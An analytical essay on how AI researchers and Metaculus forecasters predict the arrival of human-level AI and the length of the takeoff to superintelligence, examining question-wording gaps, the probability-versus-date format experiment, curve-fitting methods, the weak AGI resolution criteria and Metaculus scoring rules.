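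Grace and her co-authors do not know what caused the gap, but offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI respondents read an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". For this difference to explain the 69-year gap, the FAOL respondents would have had to think of wars or economic collapse unprompted and expect something bad enough to hold AI back for decades, which seems unlikely for most of them.

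The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. (The most common kind of answer was a job in computing or mathematics, the respondents' own field.) People who have just thought about the hardest job they can imagine will probably give a later date for all jobs. If so, the HLMI respondents might also have given later dates if they had first thought about the hardest tasks.

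There is some evidence that respondents did not picture HLMI as the survey defined it. In 2023 they gave even odds of HLMI arriving within 24 years, but of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The forecast for this task, one of 39 in the survey, was therefore later than the forecast for "every task". Some respondents may not have counted unsolved problems among the tasks of human workers, but the result also fits with people picturing something much easier than the definition requires.

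In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have read "automation" as adoption despite the instruction. If the first is right, respondents expected machines to master all mental work, including robotics research, and then take about seventy more years to match people at physical work. If the second is right, they expected employers to spend decades paying people to do jobs that machines could do better and for less money. Either is possible, but competition between firms makes the second hard to believe over so long a period.

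The answers to the superintelligence question make it doubtful that respondents expected FAOL to come about seventy years after HLMI. Machines vastly better than people at all professions would also meet the definition of FAOL, so a gap that long would leave almost no chance of such machines within 30 years of HLMI. The median estimate of that chance was 60%. AI Impacts drew the groups asked about HLMI and FAOL at random from the same population, so the difference between their answers is more likely due to what the wording brought to mind than to distinct forecasts.

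Perhaps "task" suggests something short and well specified. Elsewhere in the survey, the tasks included folding laundry and transcribing speech. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility when things go wrong. A respondent who pictures HLMI as a machine that can do any item on a list measures takeoff from a much weaker system than one who pictures a machine that could replace any employee. The superintelligence question makes this problem worse because it asks about the time from a milestone defined by tasks to one defined by professions.

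Tom Adamczewski, whose work AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single date, 2073. This is a convenient summary, but it is 26 years later than the HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the FAOL date. One commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected to both milestones because AI could kill everyone before either arrived, in which case takeoff would end without a milestone to mark its start.

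The definitions also get mixed up when others cite the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap but uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. Under that definition the gap looks much less strange, since the last few occupations might well take decades longer to automate than most. But the 2023 respondents had read a definition that covered every task.

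## Asking for a probability or asking for a date: the split-sample experiment

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor came from two descriptions of nearly the same event. In the same surveys, AI Impacts ran another experiment that kept the description of HLMI the same and varied the question format. Half the respondents gave probabilities for a list of dates, and the other half gave dates for a list of probabilities. In 2023, the respondents who gave dates expected HLMI to take half as long as those who gave probabilities did.

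The surveyors asked only for probabilities when they asked about takeoff. If the format has a similar effect on answers about takeoff, AI researchers would have predicted noticeably shorter takeoffs had they been asked for a length of time.

### How the experiment worked

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent, with equal odds, to one of two formats for the whole survey. People in the fixed-years group gave the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 should have been 50, as in the other questions, but AI Impacts kept the mistake from the first survey so that the results would stay comparable. People in the fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The questions about occupations and about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, used the same split.

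Respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question, so the two groups should hold the same beliefs on average. A large difference between their answers therefore comes from the form. The experiment can't show whether any one person would give contradictory answers, because nobody answered both forms.

The two groups' answers also can't be averaged directly, because one group gave percentages and the other gave years. Grace and her co-authors therefore turned each person's three answers into a complete probability curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers, one that sets the shape and one that stretches the curve along the time axis. For each respondent, they chose the pair of numbers that minimized the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers.

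They then averaged the curves year by year. If three people's curves stand at 20%, 40% and 90% in 2047, the average for 2047 is 50%, and 2047 becomes the group's date for even odds. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% after 34 years for the fixed-years group and after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. The widely quoted date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, comes from pooling the two groups with equal weight, though people who quote it rarely mention how much the groups' answers differed.

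### Results from 2016 to 2023

The gap is visible before anyone fits a curve. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median of each raw answer, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, does the same for 2023:

| Survey | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | Chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
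| 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% |
| 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |

In 2016, the group asked for a date put a 50% chance 40 years away, while the group asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023, the typical date for a 50% chance was 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. The fitted curves also differed by a factor of two.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the effect in 2016 with a regression that held respondents' region, seniority and citation count constant. The fixed-probabilities format shortened the predicted time to HLMI by about 29% (a drop of 0.34 in its logarithm, p = 0.044). Having studied in North America instead of Asia had a much larger effect, nearly tripling the predicted time.

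Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the experiment in 2019 with 289 researchers. Their definition of human-level AI was looser: machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The coefficient was −0.570, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so people who supplied dates gave times about 43% shorter. (The text of the paper has "57% shorter", which is the coefficient read as though it were a percentage.)

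Zhang and her co-authors warn that none of their significant results would remain significant under Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many variables at once. That regression had 16 predictors, so the warning is fair for most of them. It seems too harsh for the question format, because they had assigned it at random and the 2016 survey had already given them reason to expect it to matter.

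The evidence is thinner for 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a pooled figure of 36.6 years for HLMI without splitting it by question format, although Grace and her co-authors later wrote that asking about fixed years had produced later predictions in that survey too. AI Impacts had also seen the effect outside AI researchers, in most of the questions it tested beforehand on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework.

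The best-known finding of the 2023 survey is that the forecast date for HLMI had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey. In 2023, asking for a probability and asking for a date gave answers 17 years apart. AI Impacts used both formats in each survey, so the format is unlikely to have caused the shift, but switching from one format to the other between surveys could have produced a larger shift even if no researcher had changed their mind.

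The raw medians and a check by Adamczewski together rule out curve fitting as the main cause of the difference between the two question formats. Adamczewski did find many problems with the individual fits. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and in the bad cases the fitted curve matches two answers and is far from the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. But when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the averages barely changed.

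### Why the format might matter

Psychologists have compared these formats for decades, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. Two lines of that research make different predictions about where the gap between the formats should appear.

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), found that people can look badly overconfident or fairly well calibrated about the same kind of quantity, depending on how the experimenter asks about their uncertainty. People look most overconfident when asked to produce an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability, because they make the interval too narrow. Winman, Hansson and Juslin, in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), ran two experiments in which some participants produced intervals and others judged the probability that the quantity fell inside a given interval. Overconfidence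 nearly vanished among those who judged given intervals.

They suggest that people reason from a small sample of cases they can remember. The share of a small sample that falls in a given range is a fair estimate of the true share, but the sample's spread tends to be smaller than the true spread.

Respondents given fixed probabilities in effect give an interval, since their 10% and 90% dates enclose an 80% range. If that interval is too narrow, the 90% date will be too early and the 10% date too late, while the 50% date should change little. So this research predicts that asking about fixed years instead will produce later dates at the high end of the curve, earlier dates at the low end, and similar dates in the middle.

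The narrow tasks in the 2016 survey fit the first and last of these predictions reasonably well. For 16 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90% chance fell exactly 10, 20 or 50 years ahead, so it can be compared with the probability the fixed-years group gave for the same date. The fixed-years group gave less than 90% for 14 of the 16, often much less. For example, it gave phone banking a 40% chance within ten years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave it 90%. The same comparison is possible at a 50% chance for 17 tasks, and the fixed-years group's answers implied a later date for eight of them, the same date for six and an earlier date for three. Each median comes from perhaps 12 to 26 people, so no single task means much, but across tasks the fixed-years group was clearly more consistent in implying later dates at 90% than at 50%.

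Overly narrow intervals don't explain the HLMI forecasts. The fixed-years group's forecasts were later than the other group's both in the middle and at the low end. In 2023, the fixed-years group reached a 10% chance of HLMI after ten years, compared with five for the other group. Overly narrow intervals would have made the fixed-years forecasts earlier at the low end, so something else must be shifting the whole curve.

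Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found in five studies that people lean towards giving each category they are offered the same probability. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too. The HLMI question offered 10, 20 and 40 years, which divided the future into four periods, the last being everything after 40 years. Giving each period the same probability would produce answers of 25%, 50% and 75%.

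The drift towards equal shares can make dates later, but only for milestones that people expect soon. Someone who is 95% sure of a milestone within ten years would drift down towards 25%. For a distant milestone, answers would drift up, which makes dates earlier. The fixed-years answers for HLMI in 2023 were 10%, 30% and 50%, all below the equal shares, so if Fox and Clemen's bias was at work, it was narrowing the gap between the formats. For full automation of labor, the fixed-years medians that year were 0%, 2% and 10%, so any such drift was weak or something stronger outweighed it. The categories may explain part of the gap for the easier tasks, but they can't explain why it is so wide for the hardest milestones.

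In 2008, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues compared the two formats by eliciting whole distributions both ways. They found a slight but consistent advantage for naming the value and asking for the probability, which is equivalent to the fixed-years format. Those answers were somewhat more accurate and less likely to contradict one another, and most participants preferred the method. However, a small gain in accuracy doesn't imply that fixed-year answers should be later.

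None of these experiments tested the explanation that seems to fit HLMI best, which is that asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely assumes there is such a year. A respondent who doubts this can answer the fixed-years form by writing 5% for all three years. On the other form, the same respondent has to name a date or refuse the question, and most people name a date.

The 2023 data suggest that very few people in the fixed-probabilities group answered "never". Grace and her co-authors recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a single such answer among the roughly 857 people in the group would have raised the mean by more than 100,000 years. Adamczewski's mean for even odds of HLMI is 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never". The mean for the 90% date is 457,000 years, which corresponds to about four. At least 85% of this group gave a date within 50 years for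 even odds of HLMI. In the fixed-years group, at least half gave HLMI no more than a 50% chance within 40 years.

If this is right, the gap should shrink for milestones that nobody doubts will happen, and in 2016 it did. Both groups gave even odds that truck driving would be automated within ten years. For the job of AI researcher, the group asked for a date put even odds at 50 years, while the group asked for a probability gave a 10% chance within 50 years. People asked for a date may also picture a route to the milestone and estimate how long it would take, while people asked for a probability may think more about how it could fail. That would also make forecasts earlier when people are asked for a date, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

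### Which format to believe

Nobody has shown which format gives better forecasts of AI. In 2016, Grace and her co-authors found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the results from both. Zhang and her co-authors list the question among those future researchers should settle. Abbas and his colleagues found an advantage for fixed values, which slightly favours fixed years, but their participants weren't forecasting unprecedented technology decades ahead.

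The 2016 respondents gave probabilities for ten years ahead, and that period ended in mid-2026, so anyone with the raw data could now score the two groups on the 32 tasks. On high-school history essays, the fixed-years group gave a median of 25% for success within the decade, while the other group gave even odds of success within seven years. Language models have been writing good essays for some time, so the second group did better on that task. A better score overall would not necessarily mean a better question format, however. If AI progress was generally faster than expected, the format that produces earlier forecasts will score better, even if those forecasts were early for bad reasons.

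The format can also affect whether a change of opinion shows up. Zhang and her co-authors matched 49 people who had answered the 2016 survey and gave each the same format again in 2019. As a group, they moved their forecast for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Tested separately, the fixed-years answers changed significantly (p = 0.03) and the fixed-probabilities answers did not (p = 0.86). With about two dozen people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

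### From arrival dates to takeoff

Grace and her co-authors list narrow tasks, HLMI and occupations as the questions asked in both formats, and takeoff is not among them. Müller and Bostrom didn't vary the format either. So none of the four surveys randomised the format of a takeoff question, and any claim about how format affects takeoff forecasts is an inference from the answers about arrival.

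The direction of the inference is reasonable. Asking how many years after HLMI it will take for superintelligence to become 50% likely assumes that it eventually will, and plenty of researchers doubt that machines will ever be vastly better than people at everything. They can express that doubt by giving a low probability for 30 years after HLMI, but if asked for a number of years, many would presumably give one, as they did for HLMI.

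I would not trust the size of the effect to carry over.

Respondents had already been asked to suppose one remarkable event before considering the next, which may have made doubters less sceptical or more so. The categories also differ. Two dates divide the future into three periods, and giving each period an equal probability would produce answers of 33% and 67%. AI Impacts' medians in 2022 and 2023 were 10% and 60%, so a drift towards equal probabilities would have raised both and made takeoff look faster than respondents believed. Offering 2, 5, 10 and 30 years would have raised the equal-probability answer for 30 years to 80%.

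Müller and Bostrom asked for dates for HLMI but probabilities for takeoff. If asking for a date produces earlier forecasts than asking for a probability on both questions, their choice of formats favoured an early HLMI followed by a slow takeoff.

AI Impacts could easily test properly whether asking for a date instead of a probability changes the answers. It could give half of the people who get its superintelligence question the existing version, and ask the other half how many years after HLMI the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The question got nearly 300 answers in 2023, and a sample of that size would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one for HLMI.

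### Turning two percentages into a length of time

Until somebody runs that test, the only way to estimate a typical takeoff length from the surveys is to draw a curve through two points and see where it crosses 50%, so the estimate depends partly on which curve is chosen.

Take the 2023 medians, 10% at 2 years and 60% at 30. A log-normal curve assumes that the logarithm of the takeoff length, T, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On a standard bell curve, 10% of the area lies below −1.282 and 60% lies below 0.253, so:

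(ln 2 − μ) / σ = −1.282

(ln 30 − μ) / σ = 0.253

Solving the pair gives σ = 1.764 and μ = 2.954. The median takeoff is e^2.954, or about 19 years. The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, has the formula

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k)

It passes through the same two points when k is 0.80 and λ is 33.5 years, and it reaches 50% after about 21 years. Doing the same for the other surveys gives these median takeoffs, in years:

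| Medians at 2 and 30 years | Log-normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents (10%, 75%) | 12 | 14 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences (15%, 90%) | 7 | 9 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 100 most cited authors (5%, 50%) | 30 | 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 (10%, 50%) | 30 | 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 (10%, 60%) | 19 | 21 |

The choice of curve makes only a small difference here because the median lies between the two points that respondents supplied, or on one of them. The curves diverge outside that range. For the 2023 figures, the log-normal curve reaches 90% after about 184 years and the Weibull after about 95, but neither number is evidence of what AI researchers think.

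If the fixed-probabilities format shortened estimates of takeoff time by the same proportion as it shortened estimates of the time until HLMI (29% in 2016, 43% in 2019 and 50% in 2023), the 19-year estimate would fall to between 10 and 14 years.

There is a more basic problem, which is that the median answer for 2 years and the median answer for 30 years may come from different people. The curve through them then describes nobody. Here are five invented respondents, with the date at which a log-normal curve through each one's answers reaches even odds:

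| Respondent | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 2 years |
| B | 40% | 99% | 3 years |
| C | 10% | 99% | 5 years |
| D | 5% | 55% | 25 years |
| E | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| Median | 10% | 60% | 5 years |

The medians of the first two columns exactly match those of the 2023 survey. A curve through them gives a takeoff of 19 years, but the middle respondent expects one of five years. Real answers are unlikely to produce such a large gap, and a curve through the medians could also give too short a takeoff. Fitting a curve to each person's pair of answers in AI Impacts' published data, then taking the median of the resulting takeoff times, would give a better estimate than any in the earlier table.

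### The gap between the surveys and Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus predict much shorter takeoffs. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) asks for the time between weak AGI (a single system that passes four listed tests) and the first superintelligent AI. In mid-2025 the median of 320 forecasters was 29.9 months (about two and a half years). Collectively, they gave a 25% chance of less than 8 months and a 25% chance of more than ten years, including a 12% chance of more than 50 years.

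Question format could explain some of the gap between the surveys' 19 years and Metaculus's two and a half, but it would need nearly an eightfold effect to explain all of it. Metaculus uses neither of the surveys' two formats. Its forecasters enter a whole distribution, which gives a probability for every length of time. In the 2023 survey, the format changed the expected wait for HLMI by a factor of two, and halving the survey figure for takeoff still leaves it about four times as long as the Metaculus one. The two formats were further apart on some other milestones, such as the automation of AI researchers' jobs, so format could explain more of the gap than that.

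The Metaculus distribution can also be read at the surveys' two time horizons. Interpolating between the published points gives about a 46% chance of superintelligence within 2 years of weak AGI and 84% within 30 years. The 2023 survey's figures were 10% and 60%, so most of the disagreement is about the first two years.

Differences in definition make the gap harder to explain, because they should have made the AI Impacts survey's takeoff the shorter one. A system could pass Metaculus's four tests for weak AGI long before machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the Metaculus takeoff should start earlier and, other things being equal, last longer. If weak AGI came in 2030, HLMI in 2036 and superintelligence in 2039, the takeoff would last nine years by Metaculus's definition and three by the survey's. The survey's end milestone is also easier to reach, since it counts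 machines that are vastly cheaper than people but not vastly more capable.

The remaining differences are who answered and when. The researchers answered in October 2023, nearly two years before the Metaculus snapshot, and some would surely have answered differently in 2025. It is hard to guess how many, because their median takeoff forecasts didn't change between 2022 and 2023, even though their HLMI forecasts changed a great deal.

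Who answers probably matters more than the question format. AI Impacts invited researchers because they had published at certain conferences, while Metaculus forecasters chose to answer a question about superintelligence, so they are likely to take the idea seriously. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, which used one format and one set of definitions, the implied median takeoff was 30 years among the most cited authors and 7 to 9 years among people at the AGI conferences. That is a bigger difference than the format made to the expected wait for HLMI in 2023.

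## Metaculus questions that start the clock at weak AGI

The surveys defined human-level AI but gave no way to check whether it had arrived. Metaculus users wrote such a check and based a few questions on it. In January 2020 a user called Anthony asked for the date of the first "weakly general" AI, or weak AGI, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). That May, Matthew Barnett asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent oracle, meaning an AI that answers questions and need not act in the world. At the end of 2021 a user called casens asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, which must be able to do everything people do.

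Nobody can resolve either interval question without a date for weak AGI, so any difficulty in dating weak AGI also makes it difficult to measure the length of the takeoff.

### Four tests for one system

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It reliably passes a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In that contest, judges held typed conversations with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which.
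- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. (If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?)
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It works from images of the pages and may have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
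- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays. Anthony added this rule so that four specialised programs joined together would not count as a general system.

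A developer can meet the criteria with a direct demonstration or with a confident, credible statement that an existing system satisfies them. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote. The official date is the day the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, which may be well after the developer knew about them.

The end milestone is much harder to reach. A superintelligent AI, on casens's definition, can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. His examples include Nobel-worthy research, psychotherapy, cooking and professional sport. The AI is allowed to design different machines for different tasks, and to take up to a week to acquire a skill it lacks. Forecasters therefore have to consider robotics as well as intelligence, because an AI that outdid every living scientist still wouldn't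 qualify if it couldn't match the best athletes.

Weak AGI is an undemanding starting point, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do an office job for a week.

Weak AGI has numerical pass marks, but the date of superintelligence depends on "widespread media and historical consensus", which could take years to form.

### How the tests have aged

The last Loebner Prize contest had already taken place when Anthony posted his question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the traditional format up to 2018. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it.

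The weak AGI question survived the end of the Loebner Prize because it only requires a test of the same type, which anyone could stage. Metaculus' narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), required the organisers themselves to award the medal. It opened two years after the last contest, and its five forecasters had a median date of July 2031. It resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

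In its general FAQ, Metaculus reserves "ambiguous" for when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" for when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. A discontinued prize looks more like a failed assumption, but forecasters get no score in either case. If administrators annulled the weak AGI question, they would probably annul the two interval questions too, because those would lose their starting point.

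The LessWrong post argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows how chatbots behave can ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize the model by its lecturing refusal. A commercial model could fail this way however capable it was, and its developer would have little reason to train it to stop refusing.

The date also depends on how strict the judges are. In December 2024, 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had closed and was awaiting resolution. The forecast for a harder version, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. If Anthony and his two experts ever have to vote, their choice between a lenient test and a strict one could move the start of the takeoff by years.

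On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, with only the Atari game left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) lists the models he credited: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT.

That is a fair tally of what AI has achieved, but it combines results from three different models, and the question requires a single system. This requirement is probably a small technical obstacle by now, since a newer model should handle the Winograd schemas and the SAT as well as its predecessors did, but someone would still have to run one system through all four tests.

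The limit on SAT exams is harder to apply. Read strictly, it disqualifies any model trained on more than ten of them, however good the model is at mathematics. A model trained on a large part of the internet has very likely exceeded that limit, but outsiders can't check because developers seldom publish their training data.

Mollick's remaining test is about learning an unfamiliar game, which AI can now do very well. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports results on games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. These results don't show that it would pass the Atari test, because counting actions doesn't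 test the quick timing that Montezuma's Revenge demands. But they do suggest that the kind of learning Anthony presumably had in mind is no longer the obstacle to resolving the question.

### A milestone can wait for someone to run the test

Metaculus still listed the weak AGI question as open in mid-2026. One reason may be that nobody gains much by closing it.

To meet the criteria in full, a developer would have to keep SAT exams out of the training data, run a Turing test with a model that doesn't reveal it is an AI, and let the same model play an old video game for up to 100 hours. A confident statement from the developer would also be enough, but it would invite an argument about the SAT exams. Developers would gain little from either beyond resolving a forecasting question, so a model could be capable of meeting the criteria well before the official date.

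Few people have tried to forecast the Atari obstacle itself. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a much tighter limit of 30 minutes, had 61 forecasters in spring 2025, compared with 1,663 for the weak AGI question that July.

The effect on takeoff forecasts is simple to write down. Let C be the date on which some AI could pass the tests, W the date on which weak AGI officially arrives, and S the date of superintelligence. The interval that forecasters have to predict is

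S − W = (S − C) − (W − C)

The first bracket is the time from capability to superintelligence. The second is the delay before anybody demonstrates the capability, and each month of delay shortens the answer by a month. Suppose a capable system exists in January 2026, a company demonstrates the capability in January 2029, and superintelligence arrives in January 2030. The official interval is 12 months, although superintelligence arrived 48 months after the first capable system. Two forecasters who agree on all three dates could still enter different answers, 12 if one follows the question's text and 48 if the other follows what the text was meant to capture.

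A GitHub user, koratkar (2025), wrote in January 2025 that the weak AGI question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and a game-playing system called Agent57 appeared. To show that AI had met the original intent of the Atari criterion, koratkar had another AI model write a simple platform game and gave it to Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. Operator finished the game after several failed attempts and some coaching.

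This is weak evidence about Montezuma's Revenge, because Koratkar had simplified the game so that Operator could see what was happening. He conceded that the real game's visuals and the hand control it needs were far beyond the agent. But the episode shows that "in spirit" can be read very differently by different people. On one person's reading, the spirit of the question was satisfied in 2020. Someone else could reasonably hold that the spirit of "AGI" requires a machine able to do most people's jobs, which would start the clock later than the question's text does.

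Metaculus administrators follow the wording of a question's resolution criteria whenever they can, because forecasters who read the same words differently can't be scored fairly against one another. The Metaculus FAQ compares these criteria to a legal contract. If a source named in a question becomes defunct, administrators may substitute a functional equivalent. They can also clarify an open question, but try not to change its meaning once people have made forecasts.

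That policy governs the resolution, but it has less control over what people have in mind when they forecast. The interval question makes this harder still, because its title mentions "(weak) AGI" while the tests are in a different question. Some regular users insist that anyone on a forecasting site should read the criteria and answer accordingly. Others suspect that many people forecast their own idea of AGI. If some forecasters follow the criteria and others use their own idea, the median mixes answers to two questions in unknown proportions.

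### The medians from 2024 to 2026

Four copies of the question about superintelligent AI give these figures, in months after weak AGI. The last column shows the median forecast date for weak AGI from about the same time.

| | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Weak AGI expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 141.6 | October 2027 |
| July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 120 | May 2027 |
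| October 2025 | 332 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 | October 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | 357 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 117 | September 2027 |

The median fell by a third, mostly between November 2024 and July 2025, but the disagreement did not shrink. The upper quartile was 12 times the lower one in November 2024 and about 14 times in mid-2026. The probability Metaculus showed above 600 months (50 years) rose slightly, from 10.7% in November 2024 to 12.1% in July 2025. The question has no "never" option, so forecasters who doubt that superintelligence will ever come can only express that doubt in this range.

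Between November 2024 and mid-2026, the expected date of weak AGI moved only about a month earlier, although AI improved a great deal. The date was nearly three years away at the start of that period and a little over one year away at the end. Forecasters who read the criteria closely may have decided that the date now depends on when somebody bothers to do the demonstration, which better models do little to hasten. If they also expected superintelligence to come sooner, they should have shortened the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence, as the median did. The figures are also consistent with forecasters who had become more impressed with AI and paid no attention to the tests, so the fall from 42 months to 28 isn't clear evidence that anyone expects a faster takeoff.

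Old forecasts may also be keeping the medians from moving. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, and by default it withdraws a forecast once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. For most questions, that takes weeks or months. The interval question runs from the end of 2021 to 2150, so a forecast can remain active for almost 13 years without an update. On the weak AGI question, which runs to 2200, the limit is 18 years.

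Adding the two medians does not give a sensible date for superintelligence. The sum, 28 months after September 2027, is January 2030. On a stricter companion question, forecasters in mid-2026 expected the first "general" AI in November 2030, so by that sum superintelligence would arrive before ordinary AGI.

The contradiction comes from adding the two medians. Both distributions have long tails on the late side, so the median of the sum is not the sum of the medians. Fitting skewed curves to the published quartiles and treating the two waits as independent gives a median date for superintelligence of around 2032. If an early weak AGI tends to go with a fast takeoff, as Davidson's estimates imply, the median falls between 2030 and 2032. Anyone who derives a date for superintelligence from these pages has to assume something about how the two waits are related.

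Forecasts for the superintelligent oracle are shorter, which makes sense because it doesn't have to play football. The median was 19.7 months in December 2024, with 231 forecasters, and 19.1 months in March 2025. In October 2025 it was 22.4 months, with 240 forecasters and quartiles of 5 and 159 months.

That upper quartile is odd, because an AI that matches the best humans at every task should be able to answer questions about as well as any expert, so the oracle should arrive no later than the superintelligent AI. Yet forecasters gave a 25% chance of waiting more than 159 months for the oracle and the same chance of waiting more than 135 months for the superintelligent AI. Some of them may expect an oracle to do better than the best human experts. The likelier explanation is that two partly overlapping groups of a few hundred people answered the questions and never compared their answers.

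### Superintelligence before weak AGI

The scale on both interval questions starts at 0.033 months, which is one day. Forecasters can assign probability to shorter intervals, but all of it goes into one bin.

If the dates depended only on capability, the bin should contain only extremely fast takeoffs. An AI that can do any human task can learn an Atari game, so superintelligence can't come before the ability to pass the tests. But it can come before the official date of weak AGI, making S − W negative, if the delay W − C is longer than the time from capability to superintelligence. For example, a laboratory might build a superintelligent system before anyone runs the Montezuma's Revenge test. That system might not even qualify as weak AGI if it had read too many SAT exams, such as eleven.

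A forecaster who thinks it fairly likely that superintelligence will arrive before any system has passed the weak AGI tests has no good way to express that. She can put the probability below one day, where it is mixed with forecasts of an overnight explosion, or she can ignore it. Suppose that AI improves slowly for six years after it could first have passed the tests and reaches superintelligence before anyone tries it on the Atari game. The true interval is negative, but the scale would record this slow takeoff in its fastest category, less than a day.

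Forecasters put very little probability in this bin: 2.1% in November 2024 and 1.2% in July 2025 for superintelligent AI, and 3.1% for the oracle in Metaculus' count of March 2025. Those shares cover both very fast takeoffs and cases where the weak AGI question resolves late. Given how long that question has stayed open, late resolution alone seems to warrant more than a percent or two.

Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns the gap between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% higher than in every previous year. The scale runs from −50 to +50 years because either could come first. Extensive narrow automation might speed up growth before any machine counted as AGI, or growth might lag behind AGI while firms reorganised. Among 63 forecasters the median was about 4 years, with quartiles of −1.9 and 14.8. Interpolating between those points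 puts about a third of the probability below zero, so forecasters were far from certain which event would come first. By July 2026 the median of 69 forecasters was 3.35 years.

If the scale had started just above zero, that entire third would have fallen into the lowest bin. A takeoff question could just as easily use a two-sided scale, which would separate people who expect superintelligence within hours of weak AGI from people who expect the tests to be forgotten.

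### What a forecaster gets for being right

Metaculus pays no prize on these questions and offers few points for them. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score is an average over every moment between a question's opening and its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero.

The rule stops people from gaming questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" Without it, they could enter a probability near 100% at first, when only a "yes" can settle the question, and lower it later. But the rule also greatly reduces scores on a question that closes in 2150 if it resolves early. If superintelligence arrives in January 2030 and the question resolves at once, about 8 of its 128 years will have counted. The best possible score on a question of this type is 183 points, so a forecaster who entered the perfect answer on the first day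 and never changed it would receive about 11. The average score on such questions is 13. A forecaster who first entered the perfect answer in mid-2026 would receive about 5.

Metaculus also calculates a "spot" score, which avoids the averaging by using only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. For the superintelligence question, Metaculus set that moment at 31 December 2021, one day after the question opened, so the score doesn't cover anyone who started forecasting later.

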